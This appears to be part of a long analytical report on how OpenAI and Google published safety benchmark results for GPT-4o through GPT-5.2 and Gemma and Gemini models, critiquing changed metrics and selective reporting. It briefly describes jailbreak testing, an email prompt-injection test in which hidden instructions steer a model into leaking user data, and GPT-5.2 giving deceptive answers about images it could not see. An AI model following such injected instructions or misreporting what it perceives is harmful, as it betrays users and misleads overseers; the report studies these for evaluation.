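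TruthfulQA is the only one of the fifteen public tests with a score in the body of the card. OpenAI placed it in a section on societal impacts and used it to compare performance across languages, not as a general measure of truthfulness. Outside researchers helped translate the questions into five African languages, and OpenAI published the translations. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

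| Model | English | Amharic | Hausa | Northern Sotho | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.6 | 26.1 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 40.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 | 81.3 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 62.0 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 64.4 | 51.1 |

On TruthfulQA in English, GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by 0.1 points, or about one question out of 809. The only substantial gains were in the other languages, where a wrong answer may just mean that the model misread the question. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had narrowed the gap between English and the African languages, and illustrated this with a comparison to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The TruthfulQA gap shrank in every language compared with GPT-4, but compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 13.6 to 17.0 points for Swahili and from 25.3 to 30.3 for Yoruba.

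OpenAI dropped RealToxicityPrompts, at least from the body of the card. It said in a footnote that it had also evaluated text and images and had found no risks beyond those described in its GPT-4 documents. That may be why it published so few text results, but readers have no toxicity score to compare with GPT-4's 0.73%.

### o1 and the newer academic tests

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, on 12 September 2024. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), has a table of safety results, unlike the ChatGPT post of 2022. Three of the table's seven main rows come from public datasets.

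| Test | Source of prompts | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set | OpenAI | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks and edge cases | OpenAI | 0.714 | 0.934 |
| WildChat, the 200 prompts per category with the highest moderation scores | Public | 0.945 | 0.971 |
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | Public | 0.220 | 0.840 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Commissioned | 0.770 | 0.960 |
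| Harmless edge cases | OpenAI | 0.910 | 0.930 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | Public | 0.924 | 0.976 |

Higher is better in every row. StrongREJECT shows by far the largest gain, partly because of its metric, goodness@0.1. OpenAI (2025) defined this in the system card for the later o3-mini as the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Suppose that, of 50 jailbreaks tried on a prompt, five always work and the other 45 never do. The model resists 90% of the attacks, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because only the five most effective jailbreaks count. This demanding measure is realistic, since attackers will keep using whatever works.

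For the WildChat row, OpenAI picked the prompts that its own moderation classifier rated most harmful, so harmful prompts that the classifier missed would not be in the sample. For XSTest, OpenAI reported results only for the safe prompts, but the other rows show how the model handled harmful ones.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI trained its reasoning models for safety. The company gave a model the text of its safety policies and had the model use them to reason about each request. It then trained the model on the resulting examples with the policy text removed, so that the model would learn to recall the rules. For o1 and o3-mini, it added a round of reinforcement learning in which a second model with access to the policies scored the answers.

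The research paper "Deliberative Alignment" uses academic tests better than most release documents do. Guan and colleagues plotted each model's resistance to StrongREJECT jailbreaks against its willingness to answer XSTest's safe prompts. The plot shows whether a model does well on one test at the expense of the other. Because both tests are public, Guan and colleagues could also compare OpenAI's models with leading models from other companies.

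Guan and colleagues' StrongREJECT scores do not match those in the launch post, though. They gave GPT-4o 0.37 and o1-preview 0.66, compared with 0.220 and 0.840 three months earlier, which narrows the gap between the two models from 0.62 to 0.29. The finished o1 scored 0.88 in the paper, well ahead of both. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and "may vary slightly" from those at launch. An update could explain GPT-4o's rise, but a change in the jailbreaks or the grader seems at least as likely to explain o1-preview's fall. Either way, OpenAI's StrongREJECT scores from 2024 are not reliably comparable with each other.

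### o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI's o3-mini system card, published on 31 January 2025, includes StrongREJECT, XSTest and BBQ. o3-mini answered 88% of XSTest's safe prompts, the same as GPT-4o and below o1-mini's 95%. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT and three other tests.

| Jailbreak test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT conversations | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
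| Publicly known jailbreaks applied to OpenAI's standard prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

StrongREJECT was the only one of the four tests that separated the models. The others were saturated, and on their own they would have made all three models look nearly immune to jailbreaks. Human attackers, however, found much less difference. The security company Gray Swan ran an online contest in which people attacked the models. An attack succeeded if the reply triggered OpenAI's moderation software and a classifier also judged it harmful or usable. The average success rate was 4.0% against GPT-4o, 3.7% against o1-mini, 3.6% against a near-final o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. StrongREJECT may therefore exaggerate the advantage of the small reasoning models over GPT-4o, although the contest's definition of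 success was narrow.

For BBQ, OpenAI reported accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. It replaced the original bias score with the proportion of answers that were non-stereotyped, counting only ambiguous questions for which the model named a person. The last row of the table below applies the original formula to OpenAI's figures.

| BBQ result | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
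| Accuracy, ambiguous questions (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy, disambiguated questions (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Non-stereotyped share of answers that name a person, ambiguous questions (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Original bias score, ambiguous questions, calculated (closer to zero is better) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

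o3-mini is the least biased of the four models by OpenAI's metric but the most biased by the original one. When it names a person without evidence, it picks the stereotyped one 88% of the time, slightly less often than the others. But it names a person on 18% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. The original formula includes this rate, and with the accuracies OpenAI published it gives 0.18 × (2 × 0.88 − 1) = 0.14 for o3-mini and 0.03 × (2 × 0.94 − 1) = 0.03 for GPT-4o. OpenAI described the fall in accuracy on ambiguous questions from o1-mini to o3-mini as slight, although the error rate rose by half, from 12% to 18%. It also reported a slight fall in accuracy on disambiguated questions, but its table shows a rise.

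GPT-4o has the opposite weakness. Its low accuracy on disambiguated questions suggests that it often answers "unknown" even when the story contains the answer, which also helps it on ambiguous questions.

To measure truthfulness, OpenAI used PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, in place of TruthfulQA. It used PersonQA again for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI (2025) introduced on 27 February as its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly and made up answers (hallucinated) to 19%. OpenAI reported 55% and 20% for o1. The hallucination rates were similar despite the gap in correct answers because o1 declined about a quarter of the questions and GPT-4.5 almost none. OpenAI also ran BBQ on GPT-4.5.

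OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, but published no system card for GPT-4.1. A count of dropped tests that uses only published cards will not include any tests OpenAI dropped for GPT-4.1.

### GPT-5 and the adapted StrongREJECT

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, covers a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3. The only jailbreak results in the main safety section appear under the name StrongReject:

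| Category of prompt | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour and non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

OpenAI produced these scores by inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its own test of disallowed requests and having its own graders decide whether each reply broke its policies. It used neither the Berkeley benchmark's requests nor its rubric, so these aren't scores on that benchmark. OpenAI also switched from goodness@0.1 to a measure of whether replies were safe, without mentioning any restriction to the most effective jailbreaks. In the example with 50 jailbreaks, that switch would raise the score from zero to 0.90.

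GPT-4o scored 0.37 on StrongREJECT in the o3-mini card in January and between 0.937 and 0.981 on a test of the same name in the GPT-5 card about six months later. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime, but a change in the test method is a simpler explanation. The "StrongReject" test described in the GPT-5 card has little in common with the earlier StrongREJECT test. It closely matches a separate test in the o3-mini card, which applied publicly known jailbreaks to OpenAI's standard prompts and on which GPT-4o already scored 1.

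The adaptation has some advantages for OpenAI. The graders apply the policies that OpenAI's models are supposed to follow, and the prompts cover the content that the company wants to block. But OpenAI had trained its reasoning models on those same policies, so the test and the training share a definition of safety, whereas the Berkeley rubric provided an outside one. OpenAI disclosed the new method in the text above the table, but a reader who went straight to the table could easily take 0.999 for a near-perfect result on a well-known academic benchmark.

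The card's main safety section omits XSTest and WildChat, and includes no replacement for XSTest as a measure of over-refusal. A change in OpenAI's training could explain this. OpenAI now rewarded answers that were as helpful as possible within its safety policy, such as a general explanation without dangerous details, instead of teaching the model to either comply or refuse. It cited a separate paper as evidence that this made the models more helpful. XSTest would still have been informative as a test of whether the model refuses harmless questions.

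### OpenAI's own refusal tests

OpenAI also planned to soon stop publishing results from one of its own tests, its standard set of disallowed requests. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini had each scored 1 on it in January. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the set "relatively saturated" and said it was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety.

The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of harder conversations modelled on real use of ChatGPT, many of them with several turns. OpenAI later said it had built the set around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. This makes the set more sensitive, but it also favours new models. If a new model fails as often overall but on different prompts, it will do better than the old model on a set of the old model's failures. The TruthfulQA questions filtered against GPT-3 had a similar weakness.

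Despite this advantage, gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o in five categories, according to OpenAI. The company attributed three of the declines (non-violent hate, threatening harassment and sexual content involving minors) to random noise. The declines in threatening hate and sexual exploitation were statistically significant. OpenAI noted that o4-mini had done about as badly on threatening hate, and that its researchers had judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. It also reported that gpt-5-main had become worse at following its instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages.

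OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, allows a partial check on the follow-up. Between the versions of 15 August and 3 October, the fast model's score on sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910, but its score on threatening hate rose only from 0.780 to 0.791. OpenAI made the update mainly to improve responses to people in distress, and the score on a new mental health test rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

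OpenAI continued to measure bias with BBQ. It reported that gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3 on ambiguous questions and slightly worse on disambiguated ones. It also reported that gpt-5-main did slightly better than GPT-4o on ambiguous questions and equally well on disambiguated ones. OpenAI described the ambiguous questions as having no correct answer, although BBQ counts "unknown" as correct.

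### Factual accuracy and SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA contains about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. Its two metrics are accuracy, the proportion of questions the model answers correctly, and hallucination rate, how often it makes up an answer. The two never add up to more than 1 in OpenAI's tables, which is consistent with both being shares of all questions. If so, the remainder in the last column is the share of questions the model declined to answer. None of the models had access to the web.

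| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| o3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The small models show why both accuracy and hallucination rate are necessary. gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, but it hallucinated about a third as often because it declined to answer half of the questions. Users are usually better off with a model that admits it doesn't know than with one that answers wrongly three times out of four. The large models improved much less, from hallucinating on 46% of the questions with o3 to 40% with gpt-5-thinking.

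SimpleQA is a poor substitute for TruthfulQA because a model could do well on one and badly on the other. SimpleQA tests whether a model knows obscure facts and admits when it doesn't, while TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular falsehoods.

OpenAI also used prompts from FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact, which has machine-written questions about objects and concepts. It still split each long answer into separate claims but checked the claims differently. One instance of o3 listed the claims, and another looked them up on the web in groups of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. On this test gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access. OpenAI published the grading prompts, which makes the method easier to repeat than its jailbreak test.

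Like the original FActScore, this version of the test lets a model improve its score by making fewer and safer claims. The grader, o3, is also one of the models being compared. If o3 tends to mark its own mistakes as correct, its measured error rate would be too low and GPT-5's advantage would look smaller than it is.

OpenAI also measured hallucinations with web access, on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims that contained an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. People who checked the same claims agreed with the automatic grader 75% of the time, and OpenAI judged that the grader was right more often when they disagreed. On SimpleQA, the corresponding reductions were 13% and 10%. Web access may explain much of the difference, and the private prompts may reflect what users need better than a quiz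 does. Still, the largest improvements were on tests that OpenAI had designed or adapted, and the smallest were on SimpleQA, the test that outsiders can most easily rerun.

By October, the fast model had lost even its small SimpleQA gain over GPT-4o. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.44 and a hallucination rate of 0.52 for the 3 October version, the same figures it had reported for GPT-4o in August.

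OpenAI also adapted tests of dangerous capabilities. It rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, the research organisation FutureHouse's test of knowledge about laboratory procedures, so that models had to write their own answers. It also adopted a harder version of a virology test on the recommendation of SecureBio, which helped develop the test. Both changes made the tests more difficult, so not all of OpenAI's adaptations made its models look better, but scores on the virology test are no longer comparable with those in earlier system cards.

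### GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December, describes GPT-5.2. OpenAI called its jailbreak test an "adaptation" of StrongREJECT, which is more accurate than the label in the GPT-5 card. Because the test was "highly saturated", OpenAI removed every example on which all its models, including older versions of GPT-4o, had been consistently safe.

The fast model of 3 October, for example, scored between 0.957 and 0.981 on the full set in the October addendum and 0.850 on the filtered one. Its failure rate rose from 2–4% to 15% although the model had not changed. If OpenAI changed nothing else about the test, the filter must have removed at least 70% of the examples. Scores from before and after the filtering are therefore not comparable, although both are labelled StrongReject.

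On the filtered set, the reasoning model's score rose from 0.959 for GPT-5.1 to 0.975 for GPT-5.2. The fast model's score fell from 0.976 to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, so it failed about five times as often. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to its grader and acknowledged that the rest appeared to be a real regression on illicit requests. On Production Benchmarks, OpenAI wrote that the new models were generally on par with their predecessors or better. That was true of the reasoning model, but the fast model's score fell from 0.897 to 0.802 for hate and from 0.836 to 0.770 for harassment.

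The safety section doesn't include BBQ or SimpleQA. OpenAI measured hallucinations only on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. For bias it used its own "first-person fairness" test, in which a user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in harmful, stereotyped ways between usually male and usually female names. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias, then divided the result by ten to estimate the difference in ordinary use. The estimate was 0.010 for GPT-5.2's reasoning model and 0.013 for GPT-5.1's.

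This test is closer to ordinary use than BBQ's multiple-choice questions about two strangers, but it is much narrower, since it compares only male and female names. OpenAI still reported MMLU in 14 languages.

OpenAI did keep a test on which GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1. For this test, it removed the images from CharXiv, a public set of questions about charts, to see whether a model would admit that it could not see them. GPT-5.2's reasoning model gave a deceptive answer 54% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, the rate was 89%. OpenAI said the model had prioritized the formatting instruction over admitting that the image was missing.

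| Model and date | Selected tests | Form in which OpenAI used them | Score (comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | TruthfulQA | English and five African languages; accuracy | English: 81.4% (GPT-4: 81.3%) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | StrongREJECT | Goodness@0.1 | 0.840 (GPT-4o: 0.220) |
| | XSTest | Safe prompts only | 0.976 (GPT-4o: 0.924) |
| | WildChat | Prompts with the highest moderation scores | 0.971 (GPT-4o: 0.945) |
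| o1, December 2024 | StrongREJECT | Goodness@0.1, in a research paper | 0.88 (GPT-4o: 0.37) |
| | BBQ | Accuracy, ambiguous and disambiguated; from the o3-mini card | 0.96 and 0.93 (GPT-4o: 0.97 and 0.72) |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | StrongREJECT | Goodness@0.1 | 0.73 (o1-mini: 0.72) |
| | XSTest | Safe prompts only | 0.88 (o1-mini: 0.95) |
| | BBQ | Accuracy, ambiguous and disambiguated | 0.82 and 0.96 (o1-mini: 0.88 and 0.94) |
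| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | PersonQA (company-built) | Accuracy and hallucination rate | 0.78 and 0.19 (o1: 0.55 and 0.20) |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | No system card | No scores |
| o3, April 2025 | SimpleQA (company-built) | Accuracy and hallucination rate; from the GPT-5 card | 0.54 and 0.46 (GPT-4o: 0.44 and 0.52) |
| GPT-5 reasoning model, August 2025 | StrongREJECT, adapted | OpenAI's prompts and graders; safe replies | 0.995 to 0.999 (o3: 0.985 to 0.995) |
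| | FActScore and LongFact, adapted | Public prompts, with o3 checking each claim | Over 5 times fewer errors than o3 |
| | SimpleQA (company-built) | Accuracy and hallucination rate | 0.55 and 0.40 (o3: 0.54 and 0.46) |
| | BBQ | Ambiguous and disambiguated questions | Similar to o3, and slightly lower |
| GPT-5.2 reasoning model, December 2025 | StrongREJECT, adapted | As for GPT-5, without the easiest examples | 0.975 (GPT-5.1: 0.959) |
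| | BBQ and SimpleQA | Missing from the safety section | No score |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) replaces even the adapted StrongREJECT with a harder test of OpenAI's own, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) uses the same test. Neither card includes an academic test in its sections on disallowed content and jailbreaks.

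## Google and DeepMind from Gopher to Gemini 3

In 2021, DeepMind tested its Gopher model on three of the fifteen public benchmarks and discussed the results at length. In 2024, Google still published full scores on public benchmarks for Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. By 2025, it was using private tests to describe the everyday safety of Gemini, its main family of models, and it published the main results only as changes from an earlier model.

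### Gopher and LaMDA

DeepMind was a separate laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, when it described Gopher in December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* covers a family of models. The largest, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters and scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. DeepMind trained the smaller models on the same data, so comparing the models shows how much each behaviour depends on size.

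DeepMind largely followed the original RealToxicityPrompts method, using 10% of the prompts, and grouped the toxicity scores by how toxic each prompt was. Larger models matched the prompt's toxicity more closely, so they wrote more toxic text than small ones after a toxic prompt. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with model size.

DeepMind reported Winogender accuracy separately for sentences that fit a gender stereotype and for "gotcha" sentences that contradict one, and accuracy was lower on the gotcha sentences. This split is more useful than the single accuracy figure OpenAI gave for GPT-3 because it helps distinguish gender bias from a general weakness at linking pronouns to people, which would lower accuracy on both kinds of sentence.

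DeepMind also ran a version of OpenAI's occupation probe and found no consistent relationship between model size and bias. Changing "was" to "is" altered the measured bias, and the bias looked much smaller when DeepMind counted only the words "male" and "female" instead of a long list of gendered words. OpenAI's result for GPT-3 may therefore depend partly on its choice of wording.

DeepMind wrote that the largest Gopher model was the first to do significantly better than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Gopher's scores rose with model size, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that larger models in other families were less truthful.

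Most of the safety results appear only in charts, which show trends but not exact scores. DeepMind wrote that it had included the tests despite their shortcomings, to show where the field needed better ones, and that it did not mean to establish them as best practice.

A month later, Google took a different approach with LaMDA, a family of conversational models with up to 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) used three main metrics of Google's own: quality, safety and groundedness. For safety, crowdworkers judged replies against objectives that the researchers had derived from Google's published AI principles. The researchers then used these judgments to train a classifier that removed unsafe replies before users saw them. The safety metric suited a chatbot better than a set of sentence fragments would have, but comparing its scores with those of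 another company's model meant hiring crowdworkers to repeat the evaluation.

Groundedness is the percentage of replies supported by authoritative sources, counting only replies that make claims about the world. If 20 of a model's 100 replies make such claims and sources support 15 of them, its groundedness is 75%. A model can keep this figure high by rarely making claims, a weakness FActScore shares. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore added informativeness, which divides the supported replies by all replies and would be 15% here. They found that training on the crowdworkers' labels improved both safety and groundedness, although LaMDA stayed below human level on each.

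### Gemini 1.0 and its rounded scores

Google combined DeepMind with its own AI research group in 2023 and announced the first Gemini models that December. It tested them for bias with BBQ, Winogender and WinoBias, another public set of sentences about pronouns and occupations, and for toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts. *Gemini* (2023) has no table for any of these benchmarks. Google wrote that the average bias score on BBQ "stays close to zero", on a scale from −1 to 1, that accuracy on most of the bias sets was close to 99%, and that average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was around 6%.

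The toxicity figure comes from pre-training, before Google had trained the model to follow instructions or avoid harmful content, so it describes a model the public never used. It is also a mean over continuations of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, so it can't be compared with the original measures or with OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT.

The BBQ statement is even harder to use. A bias score near zero means little without the accuracies for ambiguous and disambiguated questions, which Google did not report separately. The general remark about 99% accuracy makes random guessing unlikely, but Google did not specify which sets or versions it covers. Google reported results for RealToxicityPrompts and, on a generous reading, BBQ, but gave only the shared figure for Winogender and WinoBias.

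Google left out such detail only for these tests. In the same report, it put its best model's accuracy on a private test of complex instructions at 87.4%, plus or minus 1.4 points, compared with 59.5% for a version of its earlier PaLM 2 model.

Google's explanation was that the bias sets "quickly become saturated" for highly capable models. It called for new ways to measure stereotyping that go beyond binary gender and common stereotypes. That is a reasonable argument for adding tests, but OpenAI's January 2025 results for o3-mini and GPT-4o showed that BBQ wasn't saturated for every strong model.

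Google already had a private alternative for content safety. It wrote adversarial prompts in 12 languages with the help of a language model, had people review them, and split them into a development set and a set withheld from the developers. It reported that policy violations had fallen over time and that medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement, but gave no rates for either.

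### Gemma 2 and the public datasets

By contrast, Google advertised its Gemma models' results on academic safety benchmarks in *Gemma* (2024), the paper on the first generation, and printed a full table in *Gemma 2* (2024). The table covers seven public datasets, six of which are among the fifteen. The scores below are for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Test and metric | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 2.6B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
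|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity | 8.04 | 8.16 | 8.25 | 8.84 |
| ToxiGen, average toxicity | 38.75 | 48.32 | 39.30 | 38.42 |
| CrowS-Pairs, "top-1" | 49.67 | 37.67 | 37.47 | 36.67 |
| BBQ, accuracy on ambiguous questions | 86.06 | 83.20 | 88.58 | 85.99 |
| BBQ, accuracy on disambiguated questions | 85.08 | 69.31 | 82.67 | 86.94 |
| Winogender, accuracy | 57.64 | 52.91 | 79.17 | 77.22 |
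| WinoBias, accuracy on two types of sentence | 59.22 and 89.20 | 59.28 and 88.57 | 78.09 and 95.32 | 81.94 and 97.22 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 45.34 | 43.72 | 50.27 | 51.60 |

Google reported large gains on Winogender and WinoBias for Gemma 2, but all three models had higher average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts than Gemma 1.1 7B, and the smallest was much worse on ToxiGen.

Google labelled the CrowS-Pairs metric only as "top-1". If it is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyping sentence, as in the original test, the ideal score is 50. In that case, Gemma 1.1 7B was almost perfectly balanced, and the Gemma 2 models moved about 12 or 13 points away from balance, towards the sentences that contradict stereotypes. A reader who assumed that lower is better would mistake this change for an improvement.

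Google tested Gemma on BBQ with four example questions in the prompt and reported two accuracies but no bias score. Gemma 2 27B got 14% of the ambiguous questions wrong, presumably in most cases by naming a person, but the table doesn't show how often that person was the stereotyped one. For Gemini 1.0, Google published only the bias score, so the two product lines can't be compared on BBQ.

In *Gemma 2*, Google compared the dangerous capabilities of Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024. Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of 76 hacking exercises, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Google also compared the two models on persuasion and on their ability to copy themselves to other machines. The paper's table of academic safety tests includes only Gemma models.

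People who download Gemma can run it without the filters that Google adds to its own products, which may explain why Google published more about the model's own behaviour. They can also check the scores, including those calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. Google used private tests for both lines and added public scores for Gemma. In one private test of Gemma 2 27B, human raters judged its replies safer than GPT-4o's on 49.6% of prompts and less safe on 39.6%.

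### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, in March 2025 without a model card. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently violated promises to the US government and at international summits. Critics pointed to the commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and to a voluntary international code of conduct from October of that year.

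Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, Google wrote that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next one would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. A spokesperson said any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager" and its lateness worrisome.

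The longer report appeared in late June, but the argument continued into August, when British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Google responded that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Google defended its testing, while the critics objected mainly to the lack of published results. Whether Google published too late depends on whether a preview counts as a release. Google scheduled its reporting as if the preview were an unfinished product, but its model card called the preview the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. People used it for about three weeks before there was any card, and for about three months before they could read the full report. A safety report is most useful to the public when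 a model first becomes available, so the critics have the stronger argument on timing.

OpenAI was also late, publishing its GPT-4o card almost three months after releasing the model, and it never published one for GPT-4.1. The promised report and the Gemini 3 card still left out the academic tests of bias and toxicity that Google had used for Gemini 1.0.

### Scores as changes from an earlier model

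*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's private automated tests, which are based on its standards for helpfulness and its safety policies. The policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. Google used the tests to guide training, then ran updated versions on new and old models and published only the difference in results. In the table below, a minus sign means an improvement in the first three rows and a deterioration in the last.

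| Measure | 2.0 Flash vs 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash vs 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro vs 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, multilingual text | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, image prompts | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

The first entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.9%, means that the model broke Google's policies in English slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Google's grader. The entry doesn't give either model's violation rate, so a reader can't tell how much of the problem Google removed. If the change is in percentage points, a drop from 2% to 1.1% would remove almost half of the violations, while a drop from 40% to 39.1% would remove very few. A reader also can't tell how many prompts Google used, whether a difference of this size is larger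 than chance, or how the model compares with one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Relative figures can also hide a decline in safety. Google compared both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so readers can also compare the two with each other. Policy violations in English fell by 12.7% for 2.0 Flash but by only 8.2% for 2.5 Flash. The newer model therefore violated the policies more often, by 4.5 points if the figures are percentage points and by about 5% if they are proportional changes. It was also worse than 2.0 Flash on multilingual text and images. The column for 2.5 Flash alone doesn't show this decline, and English safety appears to have improved.

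Google explained that the 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests, so it had trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. The last row supports this. Google also said that staff had reviewed the flagged replies and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious", mostly in creative writing with sexual or hateful content. Because the review covered only flagged replies, it could find false alarms but not violations that the grader missed. If false alarms are common, some of the improvements may also be due to fewer false alarms.

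Google had the rates for both models, because it could calculate each change only by running the same version of the test on both. It could have published them by adding one column. Google warned that it had updated its tests, so the results are not comparable with those in earlier documents, but this does not explain why it left out the rates.

Google published absolute rates for automated red teaming elsewhere in the same report. It prompted Gemini models to attack other Gemini models, rewarded successful attacks and had further Gemini models judge the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content in 24.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is a 44% reduction, while the difference between the same two models on the standard English test was 0.9%. How closely the two results agree depends on the standard test's rates, which Google did not publish. The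 red-team figures also support the suspicion about 2.5 Flash, which broke the policy in 26.9% of cases, compared with 25.2% for 2.0 Flash.

For security, Google reported both the attack success rate and the change from an earlier model. It tested whether instructions hidden in an email could trick a model into sending the user's private information to an attacker. In one version of the test, an attacking model repeatedly refined the hidden instructions. The best attack had a 61.4% success rate across 500 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36.8 points lower than against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which implies an earlier rate of 98.2%.

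Google also ran "assurance evaluations", which a team outside model development uses to advise on release. The developers never see the prompts, so a model is less likely than in the development tests to do well merely because it has adapted to the test. Google described the results almost entirely in words. Violation rates were lower than for earlier models "in most modalities", and child safety results met or improved on the launch thresholds. On bias, Google wrote that the models made fewer unsupported guesses about people in images than Gemini 1.5 had, but were more likely to make them about people with lighter skin. This is a useful finding on a question that BBQ does not cover, but Google gave no numbers for it.

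Google continued to use university-built material mainly in its tests of dangerous capabilities. It used the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a set of questions from SecureBio, and LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's questions about laboratory biology. It ran each test 100 times, shuffling the answer options each time to cancel out any preference for a particular position, and charted the average score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every test, which means it had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

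Google did not treat this as proof of danger, reasoning that a model that fails such questions is unlikely to cause severe harm, but that one that passes may still be unable to. Experts therefore also judged the model's answers to open-ended questions, and Google concluded that it did not reliably get past the key obstacles to building a weapon. Google also reported that the model had solved six of 12 hard challenges on Google's newest hacking test, enough to trigger an internal warning.

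### Gemini 3 Pro and SimpleQA Verified

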